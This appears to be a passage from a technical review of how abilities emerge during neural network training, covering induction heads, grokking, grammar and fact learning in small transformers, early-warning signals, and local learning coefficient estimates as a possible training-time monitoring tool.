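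They explain the jump with a simplified model in which the output is a product, *a* × *b* × *c*, and training adjusts all three numbers. The pressure on *a* at each step is proportional to *b* × *c*. Suppose each number starts at 0.1 and should reach 1. The initial pressure on *a* is about 0.01, but it would be about 90 times stronger if *b* and *c* were already 1. Progress is therefore very slow until all three have grown, and then very fast.

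Barez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that many gradually changing heads can add up to a sharp transition. The clamping experiments suggest a somewhat different cause. The change was still abrupt in models with a single head in the second layer, and it seems to have come from parts that are of little use without each other.

The smooth curves offer limited help with early warning, because they come from runs in which researchers had supplied the missing parts. In an ordinary run the parts slow each other's development, so someone measuring them during the plateau might see little change until shortly before the jump. Separating the parts does explain the jump's timing. Adding more kinds of character delayed it by making matching harder to learn, while adding more labels delayed it by making copying harder.

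The abruptness doesn't seem to come from the data either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads to the training examples that influenced them most, and found that those examples were spread evenly over the whole run. When the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in the 100 steps during which induction heads normally emerged, the heads still developed.

### Other heads take over few-shot learning

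Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, challenged the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates. To identify function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten worked examples of a task. They then inserted that output while the model processed prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

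Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Removing function-vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. Removing induction heads appeared to reduce it too, but mostly because some of them also behaved like function-vector heads. When they left the strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Olsson and colleagues had extrapolated from small models, with some caution, but doing so here would have given the wrong answer.

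Much of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is measured. One score is the difference between a model's losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The original finding about the score therefore largely holds, but the score is a poor measure of few-shot learning.

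Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and then strengthened gradually. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads and lost that behaviour as they acquired the new one. The researchers found no head that made the opposite change.

They suggest that induction may help the more complex mechanism develop, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* provides some evidence that induction isn't necessary, since function-vector heads still developed under a training method designed to discourage verbatim copying. A head's history can suggest what the head was useful for earlier in training, but it doesn't show that the later mechanism needed that earlier function.

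### The same algorithm in different heads

The heads responsible for induction can change even when induction persists. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tested every head at each available checkpoint of three models with about a billion active weights or slightly more. Induction appeared by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and 10 billion in OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, a related model, it was already present at the first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. Most of the heads responsible for induction at the end had appeared within about the first 1% of training, but others appeared later, and some strong early ones stopped performing induction. OLMoE's two most selective induction heads scored 165 and 156 when the circuit formed, but 3 and 1 by the end.

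Researchers who start with the finished circuit and trace its heads backwards would miss those two heads. They would correctly find that most of the final heads formed early, but wrongly infer that the circuit had been stable. Other circuits also show this turnover. Barez and colleagues and Biderman and colleagues both cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who compared circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the algorithm could stay the same while the components that carried it out changed.

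Changing the architecture during training makes it even harder to trace which heads descended from which. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), researchers made 3-billion-weight models deeper partway through training by copying layers. This briefly disrupted induction, but most of the strongest induction heads in the final models descended from early ones. A monitor that follows a fixed list of heads could miss both kinds of change, so searching the whole model again at each checkpoint is safer.

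### In-context learning can disappear

An ability can also fade after it has formed. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label an image of a character after seeing eight labelled images. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either copy the right label from the context or memorise which label went with which character. To see which it was doing, the researchers tested it with new, randomly assigned labels, so that memorisation would not help.

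The models first learned to use the context. Over much longer training, they gradually lost this ability and relied more on memory, while their training loss continued to fall. An earlier study had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the decline, whereas most of these runs continued to 50 million. Making the models deeper did not prevent the decline. Training on more kinds of character slowed it, and a moderate penalty on large weights appeared to prevent it for as long as the researchers trained, but the decline reappeared when the penalty was too strong.

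Singh and colleagues documented this change in behaviour but had only preliminary evidence about its mechanism. They suspected that the two solutions competed for space inside the network. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of the rise and fall of in-context learning, using a simplified model that selects between a predictor based on context and one based on memory.

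Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, then found that the strategy that competed with in-context learning and eventually replaced it had also helped it emerge. That strategy was a hybrid of memory and context, and it shared parts of its circuit with in-context learning. In their setting, in-context learning could not emerge quickly unless the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. This finding helped them find a version of the task in which in-context learning lasted.

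All this happened in synthetic settings. The 2023 team did not train large language models, and they noted that natural language has many rare items, which delayed the decline in their experiments. These results therefore don't show that chatbots are about to lose the ability. But the training loss kept falling while the ability declined, so developers who care about an ability have to keep testing for it after it first appears.

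### How much of the safety plan this tests

The induction-head work supports the first three steps of the theory of change, which are detecting a change, locating it and interpreting it. Chris Olah first noticed the bump in the loss of a two-layer model, then looked at which predictions changed most across it and connected it to in-context learning. But the group already understood induction heads from an earlier study of finished models. They learned from the training history when the heads formed and what changed with them, while much of the explanation of how the heads work came from ordinary reverse-engineering.

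The change was also unusually easy to detect because it was large enough to show up in a loss averaged over thousands of tokens. Olsson and colleagues note that many abilities of interest, such as arithmetic, would barely affect that average. Later researchers have used small models of the same kind to test whether geometric measures can detect changes when researchers don't know in advance what to look for.

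The smeared-key experiment tested a prediction about what a change in architecture would do. Nobody forecast, partway through an ordinary training run, when induction heads would form. Induction is also an ability that developers want, so no one had to tell a dangerous structure from a harmless one or decide whether to stop training.

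## Grokking and grammar: internal change before visible ability

Induction heads appeared in the same short window as the ability they support, so watching for them would have given little warning. An early warning needs a gap between the internal change and the ability, and the best-known gap occurs in grokking. A network that groks fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones for a long time, then starts to get them right after more training on the same data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers that learned arithmetic puzzles. During the wait, training accuracy is already perfect and test accuracy is still poor, so neither shows whether the network is about to generalise or never will.

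### How a small transformer adds

To find out what happens during the wait, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Here, totals wrap around to 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs with weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

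The finished network adds by rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 sit at equal distances around a circle, adding *b* to *a* means starting at *a* and turning through the angle that belongs to *b*. A full turn leads back to the start, so the wrapping takes care of itself. The computation has three steps:

1. The network converts each input to a sine and a cosine, such as sin(*wa*) and cos(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle.
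2. It combines the two inputs using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), and the matching identity for sine.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and adds up the results for several values of *k*. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, as it is when *c* is the right answer.

This network used five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. One would not be enough, because with *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer only about 1.4.

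The researchers checked this account with ablations. Removing any one key frequency from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When they removed the internal directions that carry the key frequencies, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

### Tracking the circuit during the wait

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into progress measures, which are numbers computed from a model's internals to track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the key frequencies, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for answers it had memorised.

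| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary losses | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

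This example of grokking favours internal monitoring because the circuit behind the abrupt change in behaviour had been growing for about 8,000 epochs beforehand. Test performance jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been masking the circuit.

But nobody could have measured the circuit this way during the run. Both measures require the key frequencies, which the researchers identified from the finished network and which can differ with another random start. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights concentrated on any small set of frequencies. This measure depends less on knowledge of the finished network, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, along with test performance. They acknowledge that their measures are specific to one task and that they had no threshold for predicting when the jump would come.

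A progress measure doesn't require hindsight. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on sparse parities, a task in which the answer depends on a few of many input bits. Researchers there first proved that training would amplify a certain mechanism, then looked for a way to track it. Barez and colleagues find that researchers usually work in the opposite order, and that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings comes from looking back over saved checkpoints.

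### Two circuits in competition

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why the network abandons a solution that already fits its training data. They suggest that memorising circuits compete with generalising ones. A circuit is more efficient if it produces a larger output score from weights of a given size. Weight decay favours efficient circuits, so a generalising circuit that is more efficient can replace the memorising one even though it takes longer to learn. The researchers could remove grokking in a simulation with two ready-made circuits. The test loss never fell when the generalising circuit was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when the two circuits learned at equal speed.

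Efficiency should also depend on dataset size. A memorising circuit has to store each additional example, which a generalising circuit already handles. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues used this to predict two phenomena that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

The first was ungrokking, in which a network that has grokked should go back to memorising and lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on a small enough subset of its data, even though it sees nothing new. The theory also implied, and experiments confirmed, that test accuracy would fall sharply around a critical subset size and that the final accuracy would not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

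The other prediction, semi-grokking, was that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly. The theory allowed this but did not require it. Among 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least 6 clearly showed semi-grokking, one ending with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy before generalising fully.

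The ungrokking result is impressive because the researchers derived the details before they ran the experiment. But they predicted which solution the network would eventually settle on, and a developer who wants a warning also needs to know when. Varma and colleagues list as an open question why the wait for grokking grows so steeply as datasets get smaller. Their account also depends on weight decay, although others have seen grokking without it. It assumes two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, whereas they expect language models to have many kinds of circuit that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Singular learning theory offers another account of the same competition, based on the shape of the loss landscape.

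*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that the overall size of the weights controls the delay before a network generalises. In modular arithmetic, networks generalised when this size had fallen to nearly the same value, within 1–2%, even as the fraction of data used for training varied twofold. The effect changed with LayerNorm, a rescaling step used in many transformers, and the delay did not fully carry over to sparse parity. The size of the weights may also be a poor early warning, since *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a different signal, argues that weight size usually shifts during or after the transition.

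### Attention to grammar before grammatical judgement

The grammar case is closer to ordinary language modelling. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained three copies of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, on books and English Wikipedia. Some attention heads in such models link grammatically related words. One may connect "nests" to the adjective "ugly", and another may connect it to the verb "builds". The researchers measured this structure by calculating how often the heads' attention picked out a word's correct grammatical partner in annotated newspaper text. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the acceptable sentence in each pair a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

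Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, the loss fell steeply. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP scores turned upwards later in the same drop, so the structure led by less than 10,000 steps. Chen and colleagues dated each change by finding the sharpest bend in its curve, the step *t* that maximises

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

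where *f* is the score and Δ a fixed number of steps. This too is a judgement in hindsight, because nobody can know which bend is the sharpest until the run is over. The attention score itself is less dependent on hindsight than restricted loss, since earlier researchers had found the structure in other BERT models. A team could have followed it during a new run.

The researchers then tested whether the structure mattered by adding a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These were the averages after 100,000 steps. They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

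| Attention structure | Language-modelling loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training lowered the BLiMP score and removed its sudden rise. But the model still chose correctly in two thirds of the pairs, and Chen and colleagues grant that it eventually found other ways to represent some of the grammar. Their conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is therefore too strong. Suppression also worsened the loss and the GLUE score, so part of the damage may have come from discouraging attention to words that are useful for many purposes.

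The structure's sudden appearance was a sign that grammatical ability would follow, but more structure did not mean better grammar. Promoting the structure left the BLiMP score unchanged, and among ordinary runs with different random seeds, the amount of structure did not correlate with ability.

The timing of the intervention mattered a great deal. Suppressing the structure for only 3,000 steps improved the loss slightly, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Much longer suppression prevented the structure from ever appearing in its usual sudden form. The worst models were those released from suppression at around 6,000 steps, while they were abruptly shifting towards an alternative strategy. This matters for developers who hope to correct a model when they detect a transition, because the middle of a transition may be a particularly bad time to change the training.

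### Recalling facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a similar sequence in a model with 44 million weights. They trained it on invented biographies that each gave six details about a person, such as birthplace, university and employer. They then tested it on wordings it had not seen for that person, to distinguish knowledge of a fact from memory of a sentence.

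The model first learned which answers were common overall. Its loss then stayed flat, at the level a model can reach using only those overall statistics, before it began to learn facts about each person. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, and was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

To see whether anything useful formed during the plateau, the researchers saved checkpoints from one model, then trained another from scratch using the attention patterns of a saved checkpoint in place of its own. The later in the plateau the checkpoint was saved, the faster the new model learned. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model skipped the plateau. Patterns from the first thousand steps were worse than untrained ones, apparently because the first model was at that stage attending to the kind of detail requested and too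 little to the name.

This is stronger evidence than the order of events alone, because transplanting the attention patterns changed how quickly the second model learned. Attention to the name also rose throughout the plateau, so researchers could track it during a live run, though they would have to know beforehand to look at names. Zucchet and colleagues used the measure to explain the plateau and did not try to forecast its end.

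### Does grokking happen in large language models?

Networks that grok are usually trained with strong weight decay for thousands of passes over a small dataset, while a large language model is trained on most of its text about once. This difference could decide whether findings about grokking apply to language models, because Nanda and colleagues found that the delay before generalization disappeared when they gave their network enough data.

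Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for something similar in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They matched groups of training examples with similar benchmark questions, and found that performance on the questions rose some time after the loss on the matching examples had settled. The loss on harder examples settled later, and the delay that followed was longer. They found no single moment at which the model started to generalise.

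OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its components. As performance improved, similar inputs took increasingly similar routes. Li and colleagues propose using these routes to monitor generalisation without a test set.

Whether this counts as grokking is debatable. The researchers treat a training example as memorised once its loss is low and stays close to its final value, which they can establish only after training has ended. In a single pass through the data, the loss on an example can also settle before the model has been trained on it, which means the model is already generalising in the usual sense. They focused on benchmark questions that the model eventually answered consistently, so the results provide little evidence about how often the same internal changes would occur without the ability following.

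A delayed jump can be misleading even in small networks. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz et al., 2026) studied a network's final layer separately from its earlier layers. In modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, the earlier layers improved gradually before the jump, while the final layer overfitted the training examples. The paper's measures used the correct labels but no knowledge of the algorithm. In a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits, however, the same measures showed that an unusual training set-up had first made the earlier layers worse, so the apparent late generalisation was an artefact.

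### Signals that do not require the circuit

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers looked for warnings that would work without a reverse-engineered circuit. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, starts from the fact that the order of two training steps matters only if the loss landscape is curved. Xu takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, goes back and takes them in the opposite order, and compares the resulting weights:

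*D* = |θ(AB) − θ(BA)| / (|*s*(A)| · |*s*(B)|).

Here θ(AB) and θ(BA) are the two sets of weights, and *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the steps on each batch from the starting point. Xu tested *D* on translating simple commands into actions and on counting open brackets, using an alarm threshold reused from earlier work on arithmetic. The alarm preceded grokking in all 15 bracket runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 command runs, while the twelfth grokked without a detectable alarm. Changes to training that increased *D* also brought grokking forward on both tasks, by about 32% and 50%, but had no effect in modular arithmetic.

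Xu's signal often came very early, which makes it less useful for predicting when a network will grok. For the command task, Xu fitted the lead time as 0.149 × *T*^1.18, where *T* is the step at which the network grokked. The formula takes *T* as given, so it describes completed runs. It also fails for slow runs. For a run that grokked after about 115,000 steps, it gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the signal before the start of training.

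A measure called RankMe has a related problem. It estimates how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, computed it for eight tasks in six sizes of transformer and found that it always fell and then recovered. The low point came before the model learned any of the hard tasks, but it was not an early sign of learning on the easy ones. The result for the hard tasks is weak evidence of a link, because the collapse came in the first 1,000 steps or so for every task and the hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn, so it would have come first even if the two were unrelated. Billa's evidence from a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, is a gap of about 49,000 steps between the low point and learning on one logic test with 26 questions.

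Scoring can also depend on hindsight. The detector in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) distinguishes grokking from early generalisation using a cut-off that the researchers chose after seeing when each run generalised. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) proposes watching for greater variation in test accuracy when parts of the network are randomly switched off. This method requires a test for the ability in advance, so it would not reveal an ability that nobody had thought of.

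### Forecasts made before the outcome

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested such signals as forecasts in 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, measuring both how early they gave warning and how often they gave false alarms. On arithmetic, no forecasting rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because runs that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before they generalised. On the digits, a combination of internal signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on runs like those used to tune it. The warning disappeared when Howe altered the training so that the size of the weights no longer tracked generalisation. Another signal, which required no labels, failed a test that Howe had specified in advance, because it also went off in runs that never generalised. It had at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning,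 but it was mostly detecting Howe's changes to the training.

Forecasting worked better when the mechanism was known. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so Howe used the formation of the previous-token head as an alarm to predict when induction would appear. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, the alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of training. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice. Howe then fixed the rule in advance, predicting that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was right for 10 of 10 new runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The alarm never went off in models that Howe had prevented from learning induction.

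Howe then tried to make the rule fail. In a language where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, the alarm went off in all 10 models that could not learn induction. Also requiring an early sign of copying behaviour removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with a ratio. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the training step at which the alarm went off. A range around that ratio, which Howe also fixed in advance, covered all 5 runs at a new learning rate.

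These are forecasts of when an ability will appear in each run, which the original induction-head work did not attempt. They concern one ability in very small models, and they succeeded because earlier researchers had already worked out what induction heads are made of. Howe notes that nobody knows of a comparable precursor for most of the abilities that worry people. A company training a single frontier model also has no similar runs with which to calibrate the alarm. Nor does it have versions of the model deliberately prevented from learning the ability, which it would need to check for false alarms.

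## Stages found from the geometry of the loss

The 2023 programme's main measure is the local learning coefficient, written λ. Researchers estimate it from the shape of the loss landscape around a checkpoint, so unlike Howe's best forecasts, it requires no prior knowledge of a circuit. If training builds a new structure, the shape of the landscape should change, whatever the structure does.

The measure comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. In a neural network, many weight settings can give the same function. For example, a network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* gives the same output with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 as with *a* = 1 and *b* = 6. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of a network's complexity. It is a sensible measure under the assumptions of classical statistics, which are that every setting gives a different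 function and that the loss curves upwards like a bowl around the best setting.

### The room around a solution

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure complexity by how much room there is around a solution. Start from a setting of the weights at a local minimum of the loss, and accept any nearby setting whose loss is at most ε higher. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of the acceptable settings. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks approximately as

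*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ,

where *c* is a constant. (In some landscapes there is an extra logarithmic factor.) The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so a large share of the nearby settings remain acceptable even under a strict standard, and the solution counts as simple. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is also the number of extra bits it takes to specify the weights precisely enough to halve a small error.

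Two models, each with a single weight *w*, illustrate this. If the loss is *w*², a setting is acceptable when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε. The width of that range is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4.

| Loss | λ | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Width at ε = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| *w*⁴ | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Making the standard 10,000 times stricter narrows the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10.

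Steepness does not affect λ. A loss of 100*w*² gives a range ten times narrower than *w*² does, but the range shrinks at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. When the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a different weight, the weights' contributions to λ add up, so a loss of *x*² + *y*⁴ + *z*⁴ has a λ of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If all *d* weights of a model behave like *w*², λ is *d*/2, which agrees with the classical practice of counting weights. Curvature at the minimum, the more familiar way to describe a landscape, can't distinguish *w*⁴ from a weight that has no effect, because it is zero for both.

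### When a more complex solution takes over

The theory uses λ to work out which solution a Bayesian learner will prefer. The total probability that the learner gives to the settings around a solution depends on a quantity called the free energy, which for *n* examples is approximately

*F* ≈ *n* × loss + λ log *n*.

The region with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues express the odds in favour of a shortcut as the difference between two free energies.

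The free energy also shows how abrupt a switch can be. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but its λ is 20 higher. Relative to A, B's lower loss reduces its free energy by 0.01 × *n*, and its higher λ increases it by 20 × log *n*. With 10,000 examples the reduction is 100 and the increase is 184, so A is more probable. The two terms balance at about 20,000 examples, after which B is more probable. The switch is sharp because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 19,000 examples the odds are about 1,100 to 1 in favour of A, and at 21,000 they are about 57,000 to 1 in favour of B.

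A learner that keeps receiving data may pass through a series of such switches, each to a solution that fits better and has a higher λ. The programme's central hypothesis is that ordinary training goes through a similar series, and that estimates of λ will show when each switch happens.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They draw many settings near the checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and calculate

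λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint),

where β, usually 1/log *n*, controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If there is plenty of room around the checkpoint, most samples have a loss almost as low as the checkpoint's own, and the estimate is small. The one-weight examples confirm that the formula gives the right answers. When the loss is *w*², the average loss of the samples is 1/(2*n*β), so the estimate is 1/2. When it is *w*⁴, the average is 1/(4*n*β) and the estimate is 1/4.

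To draw the samples, they use a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts at the checkpoint *w*\* and repeats the update

*w* ← *w* − (*h*/2) × [*n*β × gradient + γ × (*w* − *w*\*)] + noise.

The gradient term moves the weights to lower the loss on a random batch of examples, as in training. The γ term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint so that the samples stay local. The noise keeps the weights moving instead of settling, and *h* sets the size of both the steps and the noise. Each update takes about as much compute as a training step.

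Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, a simplified type for which mathematicians have worked out the true λ. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They then applied the method to ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries over part of the previous step) all led to a lower λ and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, so these estimates are meaningful only when compared with estimates for similar networks.

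### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024, final version 2025), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used λ to divide the training of two models into stages. One was a language model trained on part of the Pile, with about 3 million weights and two layers made up only of attention heads. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression in context, inferring the rule linking inputs to outputs from the examples it was given.

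They estimated λ at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They put a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, reasoning that a plateau may mean the model has briefly settled near one kind of solution. They then searched each stage for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

| Model | Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What they found |
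|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common short sequences and uses position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads develop |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning develop |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change |
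| Regression | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Makes the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples in context |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets worse still, as more weights fall to zero |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change |

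Eight of the ten stages therefore coincided with a change the researchers could describe. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time.

The third and fourth regression stages are the best argument for the method. The loss fell by only 0.12 over 280,000 steps, so a developer watching it would have seen slow, steady improvement. But λ fell by more than 56, and the model became less reliable on inputs larger than usual. Many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the model's internal values, went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall in λ, because the output then stops depending on many other weights. Measures of curvature missed three of the four boundaries in this run. A direct test on large inputs would also have revealed the drop in reliability,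 but a developer would have had to think of running it.

The matches are looser than they appear in the table. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to work together during the second language stage, before this was visible in attention patterns or outputs, so the boundary does not mark the circuit's beginning. The last language stage covers two thirds of the run, and the method divided it further for three of the five seeds. Estimates were noisy that late in training, and the researchers drew no conclusions from them.

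Falling values of λ also don't match the theory's standard example, in which a network switches to a solution with a better fit and a higher λ. A lower λ at the same loss would reduce the free energy too, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is still missing.

The claims became more cautious as the work developed. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a summary of the original version, described "discrete, interpretable developmental stages". The final paper calls the stages approximate and the evidence suggestive, and leaves establishing a causal connection between the geometry and the structure to future work. It also says that only large changes, such as the development of in-context learning, are likely to produce separate plateaus. A dangerous ability that affects a small share of a model's predictions could therefore develop without creating a visible stage.

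### The coefficient of a single attention head

A single value of λ for a whole model cannot show where in the model a change happened. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) estimates λ for one attention head at a time in the same kind of two-layer language model, varying only that head's weights and holding the rest fixed. The estimate can also use another kind of text, such as computer code, in place of the training data, to measure how much the head's weights matter for that text.

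The curves for different heads started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm sorted them into groups that matched what the heads did, as established by other methods. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or closing a bracket, ended with a low λ, while heads that had memorised many multigrams (common sequences of tokens, here usually three or four, that need not be adjacent) ended with a high one.

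Wang and colleagues arrived at a testable prediction by measuring λ on different data. The two induction heads had almost the same λ on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code. The researchers inferred that this head specialised in patterns common in code, then switched off each head in turn to see which predictions suffered most. The head with the higher value on code mattered more for repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters.

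Wang and colleagues found the multigram circuit in a similar way. To isolate simple multigrams, they used text generated by a one-layer model, which can learn little else. From the third stage onwards, the λ of the first-layer multigram heads on this text dropped relative to its value on ordinary text. This was surprising because ablations suggested that these heads worked on multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supplying information to heads in the second layer.

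The researchers tested this guess on a second-layer head that helps to predict closing brackets. They cut off the information it received from the first-layer multigram heads. This made predictions worse for nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, from about the time the guess implied, but it had little effect on simple brackets by the end of training. A separate measure of how strongly heads in different layers are connected also rose for these heads during the fourth stage.

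This is better evidence than the matches between stages and known events, because λ led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described, and other methods then supported the finding. The researchers still worked with checkpoints from finished runs and had to interpret the curves themselves. Their model is also tiny, with 16 attention heads.

### Larger models and another look at grokking

The true value of λ is unknown for large language models, so estimates of it can only be checked indirectly. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They compressed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits, until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. A model should be compressible further if its solution uses only a small part of its capacity. They also proved, under idealised assumptions,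 that λ governs how short a combined description of a model and its data can be.

Models with a higher estimated λ were generally harder to compress. When they were compressed by storing weights with fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. The compression test doesn't use the sampling that produces the λ estimates, so a sampling error is unlikely to explain the pattern. But two quantities that both drift during training can correlate without being closely connected. And even if λ does measure the overall complexity of a 6.9-billion-weight model, its plateaus may not mark new mechanisms at that scale.

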